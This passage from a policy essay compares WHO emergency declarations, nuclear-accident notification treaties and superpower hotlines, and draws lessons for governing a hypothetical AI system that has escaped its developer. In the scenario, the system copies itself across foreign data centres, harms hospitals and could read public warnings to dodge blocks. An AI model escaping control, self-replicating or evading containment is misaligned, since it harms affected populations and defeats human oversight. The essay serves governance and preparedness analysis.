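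His account of why powers last suggests a remedy, which is to make them expire unless states vote to renew them. A few opponents can then let a power lapse, whereas a few beneficiaries can keep it in force if it continues until states agree to end it.

### What makes people accept international bodies

A well-designed board will not help much if the people who must carry out its decisions ignore it. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg (2015), in *The social legitimacy of international organisations*, used the World Values Survey and the European Values Study to test what explains public confidence in the UN. Confidence was higher where the UN seemed to perform well, and among people who trusted political institutions generally. They found little sign that it depended on how well the UN represented people's interests.

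Those findings were correlations. An experiment they ran with Jan Aart Scholte in 2019 found a larger role for participation. They described international bodies with different qualities to people in four countries in different parts of the world, and both procedures and performance affected how legitimate people thought the bodies were. A board that only promises results is therefore probably giving up some support that it could win by consulting people.

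People's opinions of an authority also depend on who praises or criticises it. In another experiment, published by Dellmuth and Tallberg in 2021, almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States read praise or criticism of five international organisations. Messages from governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than messages from the organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. This puts the crisis board at a disadvantage, because State C's government is already telling its citizens that the order is unjustified. The board would do better to find doctors or engineers in State C who have seen the evidence and will say so.

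Officials may also overestimate how much the public trusts such bodies. A 2022 study by Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen compared leaders' and citizens' confidence in international organisations in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. Leaders had more confidence in four of the five countries.

None of these studies measured what people do in a real emergency. A survey by Patrick Vinck and colleagues of 961 adults in eastern Congo, during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018, comes closer. Fewer than a third trusted the local authorities to represent their interests, and about a quarter thought the outbreak was not real. People with little trust were less likely to accept a vaccine or seek formal medical care. Something else may have both lowered trust and kept people away from clinics, but an AI crisis board should still expect less cooperation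 from network operators who think the emergency is a pretext.

### Six tests

These arguments yield six tests for any body that claims to decide for others in an emergency, whether the danger is a virus, a damaged reactor or an AI system.

| Test | What the body must show | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mandate | States gave it this power before the event | Being able to act does not confer a right to decide |
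| Independent evidence | Someone other than the developer and the body itself has checked the main facts | Both may gain from a false account |
| Reasons given | It has told those under the order why, in a form they can check | They need to know whether following will serve them better |
| Inclusion of those harmed | People who will bear the cost have had a chance to object | They know things that the body does not, and the cost is theirs |
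| Time limit | The power ends on a fixed date unless states renew it | Emergency powers tend to last |
| Later review | An outside body will examine the decision and can impose consequences | Nobody can judge the results when the order is given |

A body's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the six tests, and meets them more fully, as Buchanan and Keohane say of their own criteria for institutions. A body that passes all six could still make a terrible decision.

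One objection is that meeting these conditions takes time while the copies are still spreading. A lawyer checking the board's mandate at hour 10 does not help patients who will die at hour 12. If the only choice were between an unauthorised order at hour 10 and a lawful one at hour 30, many people in State D would choose the earlier order, and they would have a strong case.

But states can do most of the work in advance. They can grant the mandate, appoint the reviewers and fix the expiry date years before an event, and they can draft the order with blanks for the network addresses. State D can keep a current list of the services it cannot lose. Since the review comes after the event, the board would then have to make only a rapid check of the evidence, write a short statement of reasons and call those who will be harmed, which might take an hour or two. If that is too long, the board could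 disconnect the machines first, without erasing anything, and finish the checks while they are offline.

Governments prepare rules for the emergency they expect, but the actual one may be quite different. State C could also use the evidence test to stall by asking for one more log file every hour, so the rules would need a deadline after which the board may decide anyway. If State C had refused to join the scheme, the board could still send it evidence and ask it to cooperate, but could not claim a prior mandate, because State C would never have agreed to obey.

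## The power to declare an emergency: the World Health Organization

States have already given the Director-General of WHO a standing power to declare an emergency, though only for threats to public health. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former health minister of Ethiopia, has held the post since 2017. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, which states rewrote in 2005 after the SARS outbreak. The regulations bind 196 states, including all 194 WHO members, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Health ministries already know the Director-General, and the regulations set out in advance what he may announce, so he doesn't have to explain who he is, as a crisis board set up by states at hour 6 would.

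### How a local outbreak becomes an international emergency

What he declares is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. States amended the procedure in 2024, and the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the new wording. It works as follows:

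1. A state assesses an unusual health event on its territory, normally within 48 hours. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other states might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two of these is yes, the state must notify WHO.
2. The state's contact office sends the notification within 24 hours of the assessment.
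3. If WHO hears of an event from someone else, such as a journalist or a doctor, it asks the state to verify the report. The state owes a first reply within 24 hours.
4. The Director-General consults the affected state. If they agree that there is an emergency, he asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, he also asks the committee whether there is an emergency.
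5. The Director-General decides alone.

The affected state may present its views to the committee but may not have the meeting postponed for that purpose, according to WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO, 2023). Neither the state nor the committee's experts, who only advise, can veto a declaration.

Unofficial reports matter because a government may be slow or reluctant to report bad news. On 31 December 2019 WHO's staff in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked China to verify it on 1 January and received information on 3 January, later than the rules allow. If a state refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other states. The amendments to the regulations changed the wording of this provision from "may" to "should".

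Under these rules, if State C denied that anything was wrong, it could delay a declaration by only two days plus the time the committee took to meet. That is quick for a disease, but in the four-state example the AI system is harming forty countries by hour 48, and State A could take 72 hours over the first two steps without missing a deadline.

### Advice that states can ignore

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as testing, quarantine and travel. The regulations define these as "non-binding advice" (quoted in PAHO, 2023), and ASIL Insights (2024) describes them as technical advice. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them, which he cannot do indefinitely. The declaration itself has no expiry date and ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, judges that the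 emergency is over.

Governments often don't follow WHO's advice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO advised against any restriction on travel or trade, but virtually every country went on to restrict international travel, according to *An analysis of WHO's Temporary Recommendations on international travel and trade measures* (2023). The regulations let states go beyond WHO's advice if they can give health reasons, and WHO cannot punish a state whose reasons are poor.

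The Director-General's power is therefore mainly to certify that an emergency exists. This makes abuse less likely, because he cannot close an airport by declaring one. It also means that the effect of a declaration depends entirely on how governments choose to respond.

### Four declarations

| Outbreak | What the committee advised | Date of declaration | Time since officials announced the outbreak |
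|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | Unanimously in favour | 8 August 2014 | About four and a half months |
| COVID-19 | Divided on 22 and 23 January; in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 | One month |
| Mpox | Against in June; nine to six against in July | 23 July 2022 | About ten weeks |
| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda | In favour, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 | Two days |

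Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned in June that it was out of control. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, did not convene the committee until August, after more than 900 people had died. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded in 2015 that the delays had been significant and unjustifiable. WHO officials had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies, according to internal emails obtained by the Associated Press. The experts on the committee agreed that the outbreak was an emergency as soon as Chan asked them, so the case shows that a power held by one person can also go unused because that person hesitates.

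The panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members then imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. It also proposed an intermediate alert level, so that WHO could raise concern without declaring a full emergency.

**COVID-19, 2020.** When the committee met on 22 January, its chair, Didier Houssin, reported that members were almost evenly split. They met again the next day, and several still thought a declaration premature, partly because the regulations had no intermediate level of alert. Tedros followed the committee's advice and waited. He then travelled to Beijing, reconvened the committee on 30 January and declared an emergency with its support. WHO knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China at the time.

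The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, reported in May 2021. It thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before WHO declared one. But it was at least as critical of governments, many of which waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. WHO's delay seems less important than the several weeks in which governments had the warning and did little. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and to send investigators to any country at short notice.

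**Mpox, 2022.** Mpox, then called monkeypox, had been spreading in countries where it was previously rare. In July six committee members favoured declaring an emergency and nine opposed it. Opponents pointed out that few people had died and that most cases were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters replied that the disease was spreading in new ways and that the legal criteria were met. Tedros sided with the minority and declared an emergency, as the regulations entitled him to do. He said that he had acted as a tie-breaker, although the vote was not tied. WHO published the arguments on both sides. Cases fell later in the year, but people had changed their behaviour and many had been vaccinated, so the fall does not prove that he was right.

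The most recent new declaration concerns the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment. Tedros declared the emergency on 17 May 2026 after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. WHO (2026) reports that this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him. The amended regulations support this order, because they require the committee's opinion on whether there is an emergency only when the affected state disagrees with the Director-General.

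There were few confirmed cases, but waiting for certainty would have repeated the mistake of 2014. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in the DRC's Ituri province, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. However, eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak, and two travellers from the DRC had fallen ill in Kampala, Uganda's capital.

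The same statement advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade. The next day, a US entry ban took effect. It covered certain foreigners who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). WHO had not listed South Sudan as affected. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that, after hearing the committee, WHO again declined to recommend refusing entry to travellers. But the United States later widened its restrictions, according to CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas*.

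The quick declaration did not contain the disease. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and Tedros extended the emergency the next day, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that infections and deaths had risen about twice as fast as in the first six months of the West African epidemic. Fighting, unpaid health workers and mistrust of outsiders hampered the response, and the virus had been circulating before anyone detected it. A slower declaration might have made the outbreak worse, but it is impossible to tell from the totals.

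### The new rules and the states outside them

In June 2024 states agreed by consensus to amend the regulations. The amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025, created a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease that has spread widely or is likely to. It must also overwhelm health systems and cause substantial social or economic disruption, or be likely to, and require rapid international action across whole governments. In May 2026 Tedros decided that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify.

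The new level lets the Director-General declare a more serious emergency but gives no power to issue orders. Some governments had wanted more. One proposal examined in WHO's *Report of the Review Committee regarding amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2023) would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of recommendations, but states kept it. They also left the gap that Stocking's panel had found, because they added a level above the existing emergency and none below it. The NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) is more hopeful and suggests that the changes could gradually strengthen countries' ability to handle outbreaks if states fund them.

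In April 2026 WHO counted 182 of the 196 states as bound by the amended text. The United States had rejected it in July 2025, and Italy and Israel announced rejections in the same month. Not all of the other fourteen states had objected, because WHO (2024) had set a later starting date, 19 September 2026, for one group. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO, reports that Canada joined in May 2026. States that reject the amendments remain under the older version, so WHO now has to run its alarm system under two sets of rules.

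WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Its unfinished annex would require laboratories to share dangerous pathogens quickly and would give countries a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. It would also give the new alert level a practical consequence that it lacks today, because participating manufacturers would offer WHO about 20% of their production in a pandemic emergency, at least half of that as donations.

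Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, May 2026. In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would take part and what counted as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). The ninth round ended on 13 November without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Further rounds will follow between January and March, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. States cannot ratify the agreement until they settle the annex, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) reports.

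It is unclear whether the United States is still a member of WHO. President Trump gave a year's notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and Washington considers that it left on 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave, on condition that it gave notice and paid what it owed. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported in May that it still owed about $260 million and that WHO had not confirmed its departure or that of Argentina, which had followed. Diplomats apparently preferred not to settle the matter. WHO's budget had by then fallen by about 21%, or nearly a billion dollars.

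### The objection from sovereignty

Critics of WHO argue that an unelected official should not be able to disrupt a country's life by declaring an emergency. When the United States rejected the amendments, its health department claimed that they would let WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. That claim is wrong on the text, because WHO's recommendations remain advice and the Pandemic Agreement expressly denies it the power to impose lockdowns or vaccination mandates. The entry ban of May 2026 is also good evidence against the claim, because the United States ignored WHO's advice within a day and suffered no penalty.

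Critics have a better point about consent. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) notes that amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not opt out. A country can therefore acquire new duties without a vote in its parliament. The American, Italian and Israeli governments have used the opt-out, and a government's silence can reasonably count as consent to a duty to report outbreaks. Silence would be a much weaker basis for a power to shut down data centres, because a mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals.

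States like the DRC have the strongest complaint. WHO thanked the DRC's leaders for their frankness about the risk, and the next day travellers from the country faced an American ban. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by early June the government was negotiating with Washington to end the ban early, while the health minister admitted that the first response had been inadequate. WHO had advised against the ban, but a declaration gives every other government an occasion to act. A minister in another country who saw this might well wait a little longer to report the next outbreak.

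Defenders of the system reply that infected travellers cross borders whether or not anyone declares an emergency, so a state that conceals an outbreak is also making a decision for its neighbours. Without an official assessment, governments would impose restrictions based on rumours. This reply is only partly convincing, because WHO cannot protect states that report honestly. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty with State C, whose government might keep denying the problem for fear that everyone would disconnect its networks. Technical help and a promise to restore connections quickly would give it some reason to be honest.

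### What an AI body could copy, and what it would lack

The office itself is the easiest part to copy. In May 2026 one official could issue a warning early on a Sunday, and no government had to ask whether he was entitled to. He spoke for WHO, under a power that states had given it, and did not need to claim that he spoke for humanity. An AI official with a similar mandate could warn State D at hour 6, before a larger body could meet. The regulations also require states to keep their contact details up to date and confirm them every year, a rule that would be very easy to copy.

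An AI body might want to let more than one person declare an emergency, given how long Chan waited. Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, is a partial example. It declared mpox a continental emergency in August 2024, one day before WHO made its own declaration. In May 2026 it was also considering a continental declaration for Ebola, according to *Day Zero* (2026), from the pandemic preparedness secretariat IPPS. A second body could act if one official hesitated, but if the two bodies disagreed at hour 10, network operators would have to choose between them.

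WHO's declaration also depended on much that AI lacks, including laboratories that can check a reported case. On 16 May officials reported a confirmed Ebola case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital. The national laboratory tested the patient again and found no Bundibugyo virus, and WHO corrected its statement. Nobody could make a comparable correction in the four-state example. If operators in State B found a suspicious program, they would probably have to ask the developer whether it was a copy of the escaped system, and the developer has an interest in the answer. Several governments have AI safety institutes that could test the program, but they would need to have had access to the system before it escaped.

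Health officials also share definitions of suspected, probable and confirmed cases, so a count from Uganda means roughly the same as a count from the DRC. For AI, Stix and colleagues found no common definition of loss of control, and the existing totals mix very different things. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but these figures include failures of privacy and transparency, so the rise would not be a sensible reason to declare an emergency. A first case definition might class a program as a "suspected" copy if it contacts addresses that the escaped system is known to use, and as "confirmed" only after an outside laboratory has matched it to the developer's files. Experts would have to keep revising this definition because it would miss copies that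 had changed themselves, much as a common Ebola testing machine cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus.

Membership is a harder problem. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report proposes an AI safety framework centred on the United Nations, but no treaty yet obliges states to report a loss-of-control event to an international body. A missing member would matter more to such a body than it does to WHO. WHO can lose the United States and still receive reports from the places where outbreaks begin, but an AI body without State A could not require reports from the government that knows most about the developer. It would learn of the event from State D, after the harm had started. WHO could not fill the gap, because its emergency power covers the international spread of disease. The Director-General could act if an AI system helped someone release a virus, but widespread failures of hospital computers would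 probably fall outside his mandate.

The deadlines would have to be much shorter. A two-day consultation with State C, for example, could shrink to an hour or two. Developers would also have to report to the body directly. The alarm should have more than one level. With small incidents occurring every day, an official who could announce only a full emergency or nothing would face the choice that divided the COVID-19 committee, and would face it far more often.

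Unlike a virus, an AI system with internet access could read a public warning that listed the addresses operators were about to block. The regulations keep a state's notification largely confidential until the Director-General declares an emergency. An AI body could use a similar stage to send technical details privately to the operators who need them, while telling the public that an event is under way and which services may fail.

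## The duty to tell other states: nuclear accidents and the US–China AI channel

WHO's member states have promised to report outbreaks that might cross a border. States with nuclear reactors made a similar promise only after one of them had kept an accident quiet for almost three days.

### Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The plant's managers first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. The next afternoon the authorities evacuated the roughly 49,000 inhabitants of Pripyat, the nearest town, but the Soviet government warned no other country.

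On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. His colleagues suspected a leak at their own plant. Then other stations in Sweden and Finland reported high readings, and the wind direction and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

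Poland's government gave iodine to more than ten million children within days, without waiting for details, to protect their thyroid glands. In the contaminated parts of the Soviet Union, many children kept drinking local milk, and thousands of people exposed as children later developed thyroid cancer.

No general treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. They could have relied on the Corfu Channel judgment, which held Albania responsible for not warning ships about a minefield, but none brought a claim.

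### The two conventions of 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international warning system in a television address on 14 May. That summer, government experts met in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, and drafted two treaties in about four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

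The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety. A state has the duty to notify if the accident involves its own facilities or activities, or those of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. It must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA, which informs the other parties. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

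The convention lists the information owed, as far as the notifying state has it. Most of the items have a plausible equivalent in the four-state example:

| What a state must report about a nuclear accident | Equivalent for an escaped AI system |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the developer lost control, and of which system |
| Facility or activity involved | The developer, and the data centres known to hold copies |
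| Known or assumed cause, and likely development | How the system got out, and which countries it may reach next |
| Quantity and composition of the release | Number of copies, and what they can do |
| Weather and water conditions that affect its spread | Accounts and network links that the copies use |
| Results of environmental monitoring | What network operators have observed |
| Protective measures taken or planned off site | Planned cut-offs, with times |

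The wording about jurisdiction and control would suit AI quite well. State A would have to report because of its developer, and States B and C because of the data centres on their territory. A notice from State B would be useful whichever of its two rival groups sent it.

The duty to notify is weak because the state where an accident happens judges whether it could matter abroad. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The levels were harmless, but the spread suggested a large release, probably in the southern Urals. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the most likely source was Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident there. No state ever notified the others of one, and the countries that detected the release could not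 make any state admit to it.

The second treaty lets a state that needs help in a nuclear emergency ask any other party for it, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began outside its territory. The other state must answer promptly but may refuse. The requesting state normally directs the foreign teams within its territory. It also generally agrees not to sue them for damage they cause while helping, although parties may opt out of that rule.

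Help depends on a request because rescue teams need to enter the country, handle dangerous material and perhaps give instructions to local people, which would be an intrusion without consent. A government under pressure might also refuse to report an accident if reporting gave foreigners a right to enter. But requiring a request means the convention offers nothing to people whose government denies that they are in danger. State C's patients could not call in State A's engineers, and State D could ask for help only in protecting its own networks, because the copies are running elsewhere.

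### Three accounts of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. Japan was in touch with the IAEA the same day. But the operator, the government and the IAEA gave separate accounts, which the public could not easily combine.

The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was closest to the reactors but did not publicly acknowledge a meltdown until May. Investigators hired by TEPCO reported in 2016 that its president had told staff during the crisis not to use the words "core melt". The government was not always better informed than the public. On 15 March Prime Minister Naoto Kan complained to TEPCO's executives that television had reported an explosion but his office had heard nothing for about an hour.

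Government officials also held information back. They gave the US military computer forecasts of where radioactive material would travel on 14 March, but published the first one only on 23 March. By then, some residents of the town of Namie had fled in the direction of the fallout. The American government told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan had ordered people to leave the area within 20 kilometres. Japan's regulator first rated the accident 4 on the seven-level international scale, then 5, and did not raise it to the maximum of 7 until 12 April.

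Diplomats in Vienna criticised the IAEA for saying too little, too late. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, replied that the agency depended on the information Japan sent and that governments were responsible for safety. He was right about the agency's mandate, but member states widened it in September 2011, asking the IAEA to analyse the information it receives in an emergency and to set out how the situation might develop.

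On 4 April TEPCO began releasing about 11,500 tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the sea to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea protested that nobody had consulted it first. The release may well have been the safest choice, but it was a containment measure with effects beyond Japan, like State A's cut-off of cloud services in State D. State D would have more to lose than South Korea did.

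In an AI event, the developer, State A and any outside laboratory could keep a shared log showing who reported each fact and when, so readers could see who disagreed and about what. Letting one office speak for everybody would have reduced some of the confusion at Fukushima, but if that office had been TEPCO's, the world would not have heard about a meltdown until May. Foreign experts who said early on that the official rating was too low were useful because they were independent.

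### Inspectors in an occupied power plant

In March 2022, Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe. In October, President Vladimir Putin ordered a Russian company to take over the plant, after declaring the region part of Russia. The UN General Assembly rejected the annexation by 143 votes to 5, and the IAEA continues to treat the plant as Ukrainian.

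IAEA experts have nevertheless worked there since 1 September 2022. Ukraine, as the state with the legal right, must agree to the mission, and the Russian managers, who control the gate, must let the experts in. The experts ask those managers for readings and access because nobody else on the site can provide them. The experts report what they see to all IAEA members, but they have usually declined to say who fired on the plant.

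Keeping practical dealings separate from recognition takes constant effort. The experts normally reached the plant by crossing the front line from the Ukrainian side. In March 2025, after fighting had delayed a change of teams, the replacements travelled through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested, because even the route can look like acceptance of Russia's claim. The experts have also reported that the managers kept them out of parts of the site.

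By April 2024 all six reactors were in cold shutdown, which reduced their need for cooling, but their pumps still needed electricity. The plant lost outside power on 23 September 2025 and ran on diesel generators for a month, the longest such outage of the war. The IAEA persuaded both armies to observe local truces so that crews could repair the power lines. In December 2025 Russia's regulator issued a ten-year operating licence for the first reactor, although Ukraine regards any such licence as void.

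In State B, inspectors could use the same arrangement to examine the data centre, with the exiled group agreeing to the visit and the army officer letting them in. The visit would have to happen much faster than at Zaporizhzhia, where the IAEA needed about six months to get its experts in, even though it already had a safeguards agreement with Ukraine and staff who knew the plant.

### What a hotline does

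During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack on Egypt.

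A hotline quickly delivers a message to someone who can act on it and who has good reason to believe it comes from the other government. It does not prove that the message is true or give either government the right to decide anything for the other.

The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union let leaders decide when to use the link. In 1971 each government promised to notify the other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. The duty to notify applies before anyone understands the cause, which makes it close to what an agreement on escaped AI systems would need.

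The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in 1987 and opened the next year, handle more routine business. Their staff work around the clock, exchanging notices about missile tests and inspections in agreed formats, so an unusual message reaches an office that is already in regular use. In 2013 the two governments agreed to use the centres for urgent messages about cyber incidents too. In October 2016 the Obama administration used this channel to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the American election. The link still worked in November 2024, when Russia gave about thirty minutes' notice before firing a new missile at Ukraine.

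A state can receive a warning and still fail to pass it on to its radar operators. In January 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

The other side can also decline to answer. China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. An AI channel would therefore need duty officers who must acknowledge every alert, however bad relations are.

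### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no substantive agreement in the public record of those talks. More than two years then passed without official talks, a gap that Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they added a channel for incidents.

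Each government published its own text. The wording below comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
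| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents", agreed but still to be established | For "AI incidents", agreed but still to be established |

The two texts agree on almost everything except what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry kept writing "AI". The difference probably has no practical effect, because both governments appear to mean the same technology. It is still a little worrying that they gave different accounts of a conversation about one word,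 because in an emergency they would have to agree quickly, in two languages, on what "copy", "contained" and "shut down" mean.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to serious incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

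Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always stay under human control. The two governments announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these will look like or when the two sides will negotiate them.

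Bessent reported a further understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first promise is much broader, because it also covers the thousands of minor decisions an army makes each day. According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting mentions the understanding. If China later let a machine choose a minor target, Washington could not point to an agreed text that forbade it.

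### What the two governments have not made public

Neither government has published what would trigger an alert. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House text does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that test, officials might well have decided in July that the attack on Hugging Face was a private matter between two American companies. They would have had little time to change their minds if the agents had gone on to a Chinese company.

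A better trigger would follow the 1971 agreement and require an alert as soon as a developer cannot stop a system that can reach foreign networks, even if nobody has been harmed yet. This would produce some false alarms, but two duty officers could deal with one in a few minutes, and the exchange would at least show that the line works.

The contact points are also unknown. The American side has not disclosed who is responsible for the channel or how fast each side must respond, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026). Bessent negotiated it, but his department runs neither cyber defence nor AI testing. The channel would be safest attached to an office that is always staffed, because individual officials can be replaced. In November Trump replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, and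 an alert sent to that official's personal number would have reached someone no longer in the post.

It is also unclear what an alert would contain. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, asked in September what kinds of notification each side would give. Trump has since indicated that he wants to share little because he believes the United States leads by at least a year. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A useful alert could list the network addresses of the copies and the programs they attack without handing over the model. But even that would show a rival what the system can do and where the developer's security failed, so officials would be tempted to leave out the details that matter most.

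The White House gave no opening date for the channel either, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. Governments have good reasons to keep the channel's telephone numbers and technical formats secret, but much less reason to hide which events would trigger its use, because developers need to know when to call their own government.

### Measuring a release

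Sweden forced the Soviet Union to admit the Chernobyl accident in 1986 because Swedish instruments detected the radiation without Soviet help. Radiation can be measured in standard units, laboratories anywhere can identify the radioactive substances, and meteorologists can use wind data to trace them to their source. A state that hides a large release can expect its neighbours to notice within days, so it has a reason to tell them first.

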